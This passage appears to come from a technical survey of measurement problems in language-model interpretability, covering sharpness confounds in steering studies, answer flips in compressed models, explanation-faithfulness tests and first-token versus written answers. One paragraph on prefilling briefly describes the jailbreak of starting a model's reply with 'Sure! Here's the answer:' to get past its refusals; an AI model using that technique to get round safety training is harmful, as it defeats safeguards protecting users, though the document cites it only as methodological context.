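Researchers can compare the intervention with an entropy-matched control instead of fitting a line. To make the control, they divide the original logits by a temperature chosen to give the same entropy as the altered output, so the control differs from the original only in sharpness. If the control moves the readout as far as the intervention did, a change in sharpness can explain the shift without a new preference.

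Matching entropy removes too much when the push is real, because a push also changes the entropy. In the three-token example, the push on the second token raised its log-probability by about 0.23 nats and raised the entropy from 0.83 to 0.87. A β of about 0.91 produces the same entropy and raises the second token's log-probability by 0.05 nats. Subtracting that 0.05 leaves 0.18 nats, although sharpness had not changed.

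A KL-matched control sets the temperature so that the output moves as far from the original as it did under the intervention. Two temperatures meet this condition, because KL divergence doesn't distinguish a flatter output from a sharper one. In the same example, a β of about 0.80 raises the second token by 0.11 nats, and a β of about 1.22 lowers it by 0.14. KL matching is more useful for comparing two interventions than for simulating a temperature. Gao and colleagues came close to such a comparison with random vectors, which disturbed the output nearly as much as the steering vector did but hardly moved the margin.

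Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe entropy-matched controls for Neural FOXP2, a method that makes Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. The method pushes certain internal features towards the target language and subtracts a component associated with English. The main measure is the total probability of target-language tokens minus that of English tokens over three decoding steps. Subtracting the English component might flatten the output distribution, which could make English less likely without favouring Hindi. They therefore propose two controls matched in entropy at each step, one that raises the temperature and one that adds random noise to the logits. They accept that if these controls reproduce the gain, the method only adds uncertainty.

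| Intervention | Hindi minus English probability | Language detector's score for Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | 0.12 |
| Instruction to answer in Hindi | −0.23 | 0.36 |
| Same number of random features | −0.49 | 0.16 |
| Full method | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The main results table has no row for either entropy-matched control. It uses KL divergence only to limit how far the steered output may drift, not as a matched control. The change of sign in the first column doesn't rule out a change of sharpness, because each side pools many tokens and sharpness alone can change which pooled probability is larger. The detector's score would be better evidence, because the stated protocol uses greedy decoding, whose output doesn't depend on temperature.

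However, I would not rely on any of these figures. Saha and colleagues write that the method "is expected to" improve both measures, in a passage that introduces the measured results. A section on reproducibility still contains an instruction to state which activation the method edits, instead of the statement itself. The caption of the results table mentions a baseline that the table doesn't include. They also argue that the first three tokens show the model's default language before it commits to one, but their protocol begins measuring after eight fixed tokens written by the unsteered model. The design of the controls is worth copying, but the paper doesn't yet provide a result that others can use.

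### Dividing by a reference patch

Another kind of rescaling expresses each effect as a fraction of an effect already known to be large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) used it to compare steering with the model's own activations. They gave the model ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then added a function vector, a steering vector built from the average output of a few attention heads on correct examples.

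Shih and colleagues measured the margin between the right answer and another answer from the same task, summing log-probabilities over each complete answer. As a reference patch, they copied the final token's activation from the prompt with correct examples into the shuffled prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The normalised effect is the average change in the margin under an intervention divided by the average change under the reference patch. Averaging before dividing avoids the tiny denominators that single items can have.

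| | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the reference patch | 4.41 nats | 2.64 nats |
| Function vector, normalised effect | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, in nats | 2.40 | 2.17 |
| Function vector shrunk to the size of a natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Three other structured directions of the same length | 0.61 to 0.67 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
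| Random direction of the same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Steering added slightly more nats in Qwen than in the other model, but a smaller share of what the reference patch added, although the confidence intervals for these shares overlap. Dividing by the reference patch's effect is the right adjustment if Qwen's outputs are simply sharper, because a factor common to all of a model's margins cancels.

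As in activation patching, a change of sharpness caused by the intervention does not cancel. If the unsteered margin averaged −2, halving β would raise it by 1 nat, a normalised effect of 0.23 in Qwen and 0.38 in Llama. This is a concern here because the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations. A random vector of that length moved the margin by about 0.8 nats in each model, up in Qwen and down in Llama. Flattening could produce both results if the margins started below zero in Qwen and above zero in Llama, but so could a bias towards particular words.

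Shih and colleagues' main conclusion, that a steering vector can work without recreating the state the model reaches by itself, still holds. They found that copying in the model's own activation at only the chosen layer had almost no effect (0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama). A function vector of natural size also had almost no effect. When directions of the same length were compared in Qwen, other structured directions worked at least as well as the task's own vector, so the response was not specific to that vector.

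Another test in the same paper is more exposed to the confound. Shih and colleagues attached the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then to the other, and measured how steering changed the margin between the labels each time. Half the difference between the two changes is the part that depends on which label is right. It was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, and they conclude that the vector is not an abstract signal for "correct answer".

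Flattening would also make this number negative. Without steering, the models followed the assigned labels on 93% and 70% of pairs, so the right label usually led, and flattening shrinks a lead. When Shih and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model solved both ways, where the leads should be larger, the number became more negative in both models, as expected from flattening. With an average lead of 3 and a β of 0.8, flattening contributes −0.6, so a shift of 0.3 towards the right label would be measured as −0.3. Their conclusion may be correct, but the negative sign is weak support for it unless the steering left β unchanged.

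### The scale problem in logit models

Statisticians met this problem long before language models, in discrete-choice models such as McFadden's, where choices reveal a preference only relative to the noise. If a person's utility for an option is γx + σε, where x is an observed quantity such as price and ε is random with a fixed spread, a fitted logit model recovers only the ratio γ/σ. If the coefficient is 0.08 in one group and 0.04 in another, x may matter half as much to the second group, or unobserved influences may vary twice as much there.

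In work on marketing data, Swait and Louviere (1993) proposed fitting two data sets with shared coefficients and one free ratio of scales. If this fits about as well as two separate sets of coefficients, the data sets may differ only in their noise. In that case, plotting one data set's coefficients against the other's gives a straight line through the origin whose slope is the ratio of scales. The line through the control tokens works the same way but has an intercept, because log-probabilities include log Z.

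The problem became widely known in sociology through Allison (1999). In his example of biochemists' promotions, published articles appeared to help men about twice as much as women. Allison pointed out that women's careers might depend more on things the data did not record, which would shrink all the coefficients for women. To correct for this, he assumed that at least one other coefficient was the same for both groups and used it to estimate the ratio of their scales. After this correction, the evidence for a difference in the value of articles was much weaker.

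Critics object that the answer depends on which coefficient the researcher assumes to be equal across groups. If the groups differ on that coefficient, the correction creates a false difference in another coefficient or hides a real one. A contaminated control token causes the same error. Researchers who study language models can detect it more easily because they can read the probabilities of thousands of tokens before and after the intervention, whereas a sociologist sees one choice per person and usually has only a few coefficients.

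Mood (2010) extended the warning to models fitted to the same people. Adding a variable can change the coefficients of the other variables even if it is unrelated to them, because it reduces the unexplained variation. One remedy Mood discusses is to report average changes in probability, which are much less sensitive to such omitted variables. One objection is that these averages depend on how likely the outcome already was, so they do not measure the underlying preference. The remedy fails more directly for interventions on language models, because an intervention that changes β moves the average probability even if no verdict changes.

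One can also object to correcting for scale at all. If the researcher cares about the choices people make, rather than a hidden utility behind them, a group with noisier choices does respond less to x. The same holds for a language model that samples its answers. If an intervention flattens the output distribution and doubles the frequency of harmful replies, users receive twice as many of them, and subtracting the part due to β would conceal that increase. The correction is appropriate for claims about what the model favours, and the uncorrected frequency for claims about what it will output at a given temperature.

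## Counting changed answers in compressed models and in tests of explanations

A count of changed top answers needs no correction for sharpness, but an intervention can move every margin and still change few answers. The number it changes depends on how many items were already close to a tie. Research on compressed models has measured this dependence in the most detail.

### Stable accuracy, changed answers

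Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) or by deleting weights or whole layers. Developers usually check the compressed model's accuracy on benchmarks. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which kept the weights at 8 bits, caused few flips.

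These figures count only answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of flips by 19% on one benchmark and by 43% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the probability of the most likely option minus that of the second most likely. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the top margin on MMLU averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Compression changes all the probabilities a little, which is more likely to reverse the order of two options if their probabilities were close. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

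Suppose the model had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The scheme would make 30 right answers wrong and change about 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by 1.2 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues note that the share is usually higher than a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. Their 43% figure for MMLU would imply that about 28 of the 53 became right, so accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points although 83 answers had changed.

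An average log-probability can hide changes in a similar way. On encyclopaedia text, the compressed models' log-probabilities looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added, and much of this noise, though not all, cancels in the perplexity. If the original model's probabilities match the text, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence of the new output from the old one.

### From moved probability to changed answers

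*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares quantized models with their originals by total variation, among other measures. For two distributions p and q over the same tokens, this is

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how total variation relates to flips in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The alterations included rounding the weights, pruning them, removing layers and adding random noise. Each copy read the same text as its original, so at every position both predicted the next token from the same preceding words. The flip rate is the share of positions where their top tokens differed.

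The flip rate was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of flip rate to average total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. If compression moves 4% of the probability on average, we should expect it to change about 4.2% of the top tokens.

The flip rate is approximately κ√KL, where KL is the KL divergence and κ is a constant that must be fitted. The square root appears because a small change ε in the logits changes margins in proportion to ε but KL in proportion to ε². κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so a KL of 0.01 could correspond to a flip rate anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens.

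Most of this variation arises because researchers average KL over tokens before taking the square root. If each of 100 positions has a KL of 0.01, the square roots add up to 10. If one position has a KL of 1 and the rest have a KL of 0, the average KL is the same but the square roots add up to 1. Worked solutions to maths problems are closer to the second case, since the model is nearly certain of most tokens.

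The match between flips and total variation is empirical and does not follow from the definitions. Felicio proves that a token can flip only if the total variation at its position is at least half the leading token's lead in probability. This limit on the flip rate is loose, and the compressed copies reached a median of 16% of it. The ratio of flips to total variation was near one because compression disturbed the logits much as random noise would. Where the top two tokens were close, compression reduced the leader's margin in 50.4% of cases, so it had almost no bias for or against the existing answer.

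By contrast, a change of sharpness moves probability without causing flips. In the three-token example, halving β moves 0.16 of the probability from the first token to the other two. If an intervention only changed sharpness at every position, the ratio of flips to total variation would be zero. A ratio far below one would suggest that the intervention mostly rescaled the output or raised the probability of answers that were already leading. Felicio did not test steering and warns that fine-tuned models need their own check.

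### The temperature test

Felicio also divided the logits of both the original and the copy by the same temperature T. This doesn't change any top token, so the number of flips stays the same and only the total variation changes. The table shows the total variation for two invented items with two options each.

| Margin in the original and in the copy | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.25 | T close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
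| 0.3 and −0.3 (a flip) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 1 and 0.5 (no flip) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 |

As T approaches zero, each distribution puts all its probability on its top token. The total variation at a position is then 1 if the top tokens differ and 0 if they agree, so its average equals the flip rate. The measured ratios are consistent with this, with a median of 1.01 at T = 0.25, 1.07 at T = 1 and 1.11 at T = 2. At T = 2, individual ratios ranged from 0.82 to 1.63.

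The test shows that total variation depends on the temperature at which researchers read the output. It rescales both models equally, so it doesn't imitate an intervention that changes the sharpness of only one of them. *Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a temperature of 1 throughout, which keeps its comparisons consistent.

### Predictions registered in advance

Felicio registered several predictions before having eight of the models write solutions to Python exercises, a kind of text absent from the main study. The median ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight. The registered range of 0.76 to 1.29 was much wider and therefore easy to meet, but the narrow spread of the results is good evidence. Three predictions about KL each failed in at least half the models.

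A second registered test used three new models. It included versions compressed with real deployment software because the main study had only simulated compression. The ratio stayed within the expected band for 37 of these 38 versions. But across all altered copies, the median ratio on code was 0.91 for one model and 0.987 for another, both below the registered minimum of 0.99.

Rounding in the output can also create flips. Many models compute logits in a 16-bit format. At the usual size of logits, the steps in this format are 0.06 to 0.25 nats wide, so the top two tokens sometimes tie exactly. These ties occurred at a median of 1.2% of positions, and they account for most flips after a very small perturbation. Felicio recommends computing the final logits in 32 bits.

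Users of speculative decoding need to know the number of matching top tokens. This method speeds up a large model by letting a faster one draft several tokens ahead. If the large model always outputs its top token, it accepts a drafted token only when the two match. Total variation predicted the measured acceptance rates with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. If the models sample their output, the expected acceptance rate at each position is one minus the total variation, so a change in one model's sharpness affects it.

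Flip rates don't measure how harmful the changes are. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that gave the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on a set of maths problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Why flips depend on near-ties

Suppose an intervention lowers every margin by the same small amount s. An item flips only if its margin was between 0 and s. If f(0) is the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of items per nat of margin just around a tie, then

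share flipped ≈ f(0) × s

Felicio's version replaces s with the average size of the shift and divides by two, because about half the disturbances increase the leader's margin and so can't change the answer. The density in this version is that of the leader's margin, which is never negative. The measured flip rates were between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rates, depending on the kind of text.

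The formula also explains the temperature test. Dividing all logits by T multiplies the density at zero by T and divides every shift by T, so their product stays the same.

In a worked example, the margins of 200 items follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 1.5, so 9.1% of them are below zero. Shifting every margin by −0.5 raises that share to 15.9%, which flips about 14 items. The density at zero is 0.109 per nat, so the formula predicts that 5.5% of the items, or about 11, will flip. This prediction is too low because more items have margins near 0.5 than near zero. The formula is more accurate for smaller shifts.

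Halving every margin instead lowers the mean from 2 to 1, twice the change the shift produced, but flips no items.

The same shift flips far fewer answers on an easier set of questions. If the mean margin were 5 with the same spread, a shift of −0.5 would flip about 0.2 items in 200. A small flip count can therefore mean a weak intervention or a dataset with few near-ties. The dependence on margins also explains why patches that removed nearly half a margin had low interchange accuracy, and why answers changed in uneven steps as steering grew stronger. In the compression study, the same 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but 3% to 6% on an easier test.

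Only items with margins near zero flip, so counting flips requires a larger sample than measuring margins does. The table shows roughly how many items would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift of −0.5 at the 5% significance level.

| Design | Using margins | Using answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions with and without the intervention | 140 in each condition | 370 in each condition |
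| Same questions, every margin shifted by exactly −0.5 | a handful | 116 |
| Same questions, shifts averaging −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 | 34 | about 90 |

In the second row, all the flips go the same way, and a standard two-sided test needs at least six of them. The third row is the most realistic, since interventions rarely affect every question equally. It assumes that the size of the shift is unrelated to the starting margin. Counting answers then takes two to three times as many items as measuring margins. It would take many more on the easier questions, where almost no item has a margin near zero.

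The greater power of margins also applies to changes that researchers may not want to detect. Halving every margin in the example would cause a significant fall in the mean with only about seven items. More data can't correct this problem, because it only makes the fall more significant. Plotting each margin's change against its starting value, as with the yes-or-no questions, would reveal the halving.

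### Testing whether explanations mention the cause

Flip counts also appear in research on whether a model's explanations are faithful, meaning that they report what influenced its answer. Here the intervention is a change to the input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a counterfactual test that inserts words into a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the inserted words influenced the answer, so the new explanation should mention them.

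In one example, the model had to classify a sentence about a man in a black suit as supporting, contradicting or leaving open the statement "A tall person in a suit". It first answered that the sentence leaves the statement open. When the researchers changed the statement to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered that the sentence contradicts it, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person". The test counts this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue".

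The highest rate of detected unfaithfulness was 59%, for a small fine-tuned model on common-sense questions. The researchers found an insertion that changed the answer on 67% of the questions, and the explanation left out the inserted words on 88% of those, or 59% of all the questions. The 67% figure depends on how many answers were near a tie and how many insertions the researchers tried, so a model whose answers flip easily gets a worse score even if its explanations are no less faithful. Atanasova and colleagues caution that their figures are not an overall estimate of unfaithfulness.

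Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object that a model can get a perfect score on the test by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the question always includes the inserted word. They also object that an insertion counts as important if it moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves it from 1% to 49%.

Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), measures each insertion's effect by the total variation between the model's answer probabilities before and after it. The score is the correlation between this effect and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the question in the explanation no longer raises the score, because the explanation then mentions harmless words as often as influential ones. In one of their examples, inserting "joyous" into a sentence about horses lowered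 the probability of "neutral" from 75% to 5%, a total variation of 0.70, and the explanation mentioned the word.

The two tests can give opposite results. The table shows them for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which answered before explaining.

| Dataset | Explanations omitting a word that flipped the answer | CCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
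| Common-sense questions with five options (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for the five-option questions are the most faithful by the old test but the least faithful by the new one, because they are long and repeat much of the question, so mentioning a word is weak evidence that the word mattered.

But the new test had made two changes at once, replacing flips with probabilities and a simple rate with a correlation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) separated these changes in a study of 75 models by introducing the phi-CCT, which correlates mentions with flips rather than with probabilities. Across the paper's experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, whereas the original test accounted for 9%. The correlation was therefore the important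 improvement, and the probabilities added little to the overall scores.

The probabilities mattered so little because intermediate effects were rare. Most inserted words barely changed the output, and most of those that changed the probabilities a lot also changed the answer. Dropping the probabilities is also practical, because companies don't always provide them and they are awkward to extract when the answer comes after a long explanation.

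Counting flips remains common in this field. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the original test with 20 random insertions per question. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) rewrites an explanation to support a different answer, then checks whether the model's prediction changes to that answer.

### Rare flips and long explanations

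The phi-CCT still depends on how often answers flip. In the 2025 study, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of the largest Qwen 2.5 model on ComVE. With so few flips, the correlation penalises explanations much more for mentioning harmless words than for leaving out influential ones. The next table shows this effect with invented mention rates.

| | Mentions words that flipped the answer | Mentions other inserted words | phi-CCT if 50% of insertions flip the answer | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
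|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanations | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Short explanations | 50% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The same long explanations score higher when flips are common and lower when they are rare. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose another measure, F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations of several lengths and, for each length, plot how often the explanations mention influential words against how often they mention harmless ones. The score is the area under the curve, from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones. It doesn't depend on the proportion of flips, but it is still imprecise when there are few of them. On all these measures, larger and more accurate models gave more faithful explanations.

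### Does sharpness affect the probability version?

In principle, a change in sharpness can affect the CCT. The correlation would stay the same if every total variation were multiplied by the same number, but sharpening changes them by different factors. As β grows, the total variation tends towards 1 for insertions that flip the answer and towards 0 for the others, as in Felicio's temperature test, so the CCT approaches the phi-CCT.

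Four invented insertions into questions with two options show how much this can matter.

| Margin before and after the insertion | Mentioned in the explanation | Total variation at β = 1 | Total variation at β = 4 | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | yes | 0.46 | 0.96 | yes |
| 2 and 0.5 | yes | 0.26 | 0.12 | no |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | no | 0.10 | 0.38 | yes |
| 3 and 2.8 | no | 0.01 | below 0.01 | no |

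The CCT is 0.89 at β = 1 and 0.47 at β = 4, while the phi-CCT is 0 at both. Two models could therefore give the same answers and explanations but have very different CCT scores because one is more confident.

Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, often have probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than models trained only to predict text. In the 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues fitted a separate line for each group and found, somewhat reassuringly, that the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the CCT for instruction-tuned models and 94% for the others. But separate lines can hide a constant difference between the groups, so this result doesn't show that a sharper model and a flatter one with equally faithful explanations would get the same CCT. A direct test would rescale one model's answer probabilities by several values of β and recompute its score each time.

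An inserted word can also change the sharpness within a single question. If an odd adjective lowers the probability of the favored of two options from 90% to 75%, as halving β would, the total variation is 0.15 and the answer stays the same. The CCT then counts the adjective as moderately influential, and an explanation scores higher for mentioning it. That is reasonable if the explanation should account for the model's confidence, but not if it only has to account for the model's choice.

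Differences in confidence may also carry information about faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. In leading proprietary models, the explanations helped more when the model had stated high confidence in its answer, even though stated confidence did not predict whether the answer was correct. Smaller open models showed no consistent pattern. Stated confidence differs from the sharpness of the output, but if the two are related, removing every difference in sharpness could also remove part of what the test should measure.

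## First-token choices and written answers

A count of changed answers depends on how the researcher determines the model's answer. The researcher can take the option letter with the highest probability at the first position of the reply. They can also let the model write a reply by greedy decoding, which outputs the most probable token at every step, and read the choice from the text. Others sample many replies and record the share that give each answer. Researchers can also give the model tools and count what it does with them, as Berg and Kaiser did when they let a model clear its own steering.

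| Measure | Main weakness | Changes with sharpness alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Top option letter at the first position | The reply may not start with its answer | No |
| Greedy written answer | Someone has to interpret the text | No |
| Share of sampled answers | A precise estimate needs many replies | Yes |
| Action taken with a tool | Rare actions need many trials, and a malformed call can pass for inaction | Yes, if the model samples its output |

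These measures can disagree about the same model and question, so an intervention may flip one and leave another unchanged.

### Disagreement between the first token and the text

Two studies from 2024 measured how often a model's first-token choice differed from the choice in its written answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 opinion-survey questions, with the options in ten different orders. The two choices differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, and the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest refusal rate, 51.4%. However, a considerable share of mismatches were unrelated to refusals.

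The wording of the prompt also affected first-token choices more than written answers. When the prompt included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, made the same comparison on MMLU, the set of four-option exam questions.

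| Model | Choices that differ | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so its answer letter was the third token. Reading the choice from that token instead of the first made it slightly more stable under rewording, but still less stable than the written answer. Mistral's first-token choices and written answers were almost equally accurate, although they differed on one question in ten. Similarly, a compressed model can keep its accuracy while many of its answers change.

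The smaller Llama 2 model refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios, yet the first-token method assigned it an answer to each. Its written responses received a perfect score for lack of letter bias, because the score compares how often the model is right when the correct answer is A, B, C or D, and a model that never answers is right zero times for each letter. Any report of bias in written answers should therefore include the refusal rate.

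Results from written answers also depend on how the answers are classified. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that searching for a letter followed by a full stop classified only 55% of replies correctly, while a Mistral model they fine-tuned on labelled replies reached 99%. An intervention that changes a model's style could lower that accuracy, so researchers should check the classifier on both ordinary and altered replies.

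### Misalignment, misinterpretation and prefilling

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways the first token can mislead. In misalignment, the reply opens with a token that is not an option, as in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, it opens with a valid option letter used for another purpose, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

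Their remedy is prefilling. They write the start of the model's reply themselves ("Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:") and read the probabilities of the next token. The table shows how often that token was an option letter on MMLU, and how accurate the models were when the researchers considered only the letters.

| Model | Top token is a letter, without prefix | With prefix | Accuracy among letters, without prefix | With prefix |
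|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Prefilling almost eliminated misalignment in Llama but left it in most of Phi-4's replies. It slightly lowered Mistral-Nemo's share of valid first tokens on a set of questions about social situations, from 56.5% to 53.9%.

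A model can rank the correct letter above the others even when its top token isn't a letter. On science questions without the prefix, Llama's top token was a letter 2.4% of the time, but its highest-ranked letter was correct 97.1% of the time. On the same questions, Gemma-2-9B's highest-ranked letter was correct 31.8% of the time without the prefix and 98.3% with it. A low rate of valid first tokens is therefore a reason to check the ranking against written answers, but it doesn't prove the ranking wrong.

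The evidence on misinterpretation is less direct. Cappelletti and colleagues counted the different tokens that followed a valid letter, reasoning that a real answer ends or continues predictably. They divided this count by the percentage of valid first tokens. With prefilling, the result fell from 4.38 to 0.05 in Llama and from 0.19 to 0.09 in Mistral-Nemo. But a rise in validity alone would lower this figure. Undoing the division shows that the count itself fell from about 42 to 5 in Llama but stayed between 5 and 6 in Mistral-Nemo. The measure also doesn't show what the letter meant in any particular reply.

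Prefilling can hide refusals caused by an intervention. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, where an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If steering makes a model refuse a question, a prefilled reply may still contain an answer letter. Researchers who prefill should use the same opening with and without the intervention, and let the model answer some of the questions freely.

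### When the letters hold little of the probability

An intervention can make a model's first-token choice differ from its written answer, even if the two matched before. A steering vector might make the model begin by explaining itself, refusing, or repeating a word related to the steered concept. Strong steering can have this effect whatever the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the distribution eventually collapses onto a few tokens, which may not include the answer letters.

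Suppose that steering changes the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.004 and that of B from 0.30 to 0.006, because the model now almost always begins with "I". The log-probability margin of A over B falls from 0.69 to −0.41, which counts as a flip from A to B. Yet few replies would begin with either letter, and a reply that begins with "I" may end in A, B or a refusal.

A simple decomposition separates the two changes. Let M be the total probability of the listed options. Then

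log p(A) = log M + log (p(A)/M)

In the example, the log-probability of A falls by 5.01 nats, of which 4.50 come from the fall in M and 0.51 from the fall in A's share. The margin and the renormalised probability both discard M, so they can't show that the model has stopped answering in letters.

When M is small, small changes in the opening words can also have a large effect on a margin. Suppose the tokens "A" and "B" each have a probability of 0.05%, and an intervention makes sentences such as "A possible answer could be C" slightly more common, which raises the probability of "A" to 0.5%. The margin of A over B rises from 0 to 2.3 nats, although the model's preference for option A has not changed.

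In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT was asked to score a research article 1*, 2*, 3* or 4*, and its token probabilities differed greatly between two positions in the same reply. At the first position, "Score" had a probability of 77% and "3" had 0.06%. The digit "2" was not among the five tokens listed, so the margin between "3" and "2" could not be calculated there. At the position where the score appeared, "3" had a probability of 99.7% and its margin over "2" was 5.75 nats.

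Reporting M with and without the intervention is an easy safeguard. With four options, if M is above 80%, the top token must be one of the letters, because the most likely letter has more than 20% and any token outside the options has less. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) uses M as a metric and explains why it does not measure quality. Listing the options in the prompt shows the model which strings count as answers, which raises M without necessarily making the correct answer more likely.

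The temperature confound also affects M. If the letter A has a probability of 0.90 and a thousand other tokens have 0.0001 each, lowering β to 0.8 reduces A's probability to 0.59. A moderate fall in M can therefore come from flattening alone. The top token shows whether the model has begun to open its replies differently.

The choice between raw and renormalised probabilities also affects conclusions about confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed calibration error both ways for five small models. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on film reviews, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after renormalising. The labels must have had almost none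 of the raw probability in that case, but their renormalised probabilities matched the model's accuracy well.

The effect of steering can also depend on which answer was more probable beforehand. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a fixed vector built to favour correct answers did so in Gemma-3-4B only where the correct answer was already more probable than the wrong one. It favoured the wrong answer where that was more probable. Sharpening would produce the same pattern because it widens any existing lead, so a count of flips is needed as well as a comparison of probabilities.

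### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its first token usually doesn't match its final answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason step by step about science questions but scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 14%, compared with 80% for prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. But most of the replies were right. Searching them for phrases such as "Final answer" raised measured accuracy to 76%, and appending "Final answer:" and letting the model choose a letter raised it to 81%. Scoring only the first character could therefore make a steering vector that just encourages explanations appear to destroy a model's knowledge.

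When a model reasons before answering, its first token may reveal little about the final answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and measured how often the solutions were correct. Gemma4-31B-it put nearly all its probability on one first token but was about equally accurate when it began with the others. But in a base model, whose first-token probabilities were more spread out, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth.

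Some reasoning models separate their reasoning from the reply with special markers. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, therefore read the answer's probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. This is the natural position, but the probabilities there are conditional on the reasoning that the model happened to write. If r stands for one piece of reasoning, the overall probability of an answer a is

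p(a) = Σᵣ p(r) · p(a | r)

By the time the model has written "so the answer must be B", the probability of B is close to 1. Suppose 20% of the reasoning texts lead to B and 80% to A, and the model follows each text's conclusion with a probability of 99.9%. The margin of B over A is then 6.9 after some texts and −6.9 after others, with an average of −4.1. But the model answers B about 20% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of −1.4. Researchers should therefore average the probabilities over reasoning texts, not the margins.

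The average margin is also more sensitive to a change in sharpness. If an intervention halves β at the answer token alone, the average margin goes from −4.1 to −2.1, while the probability of B rises only from 20% to 22%. An intervention that affects the reasoning might instead double the share of texts that lead to B and leave the size of every margin at 6.9.

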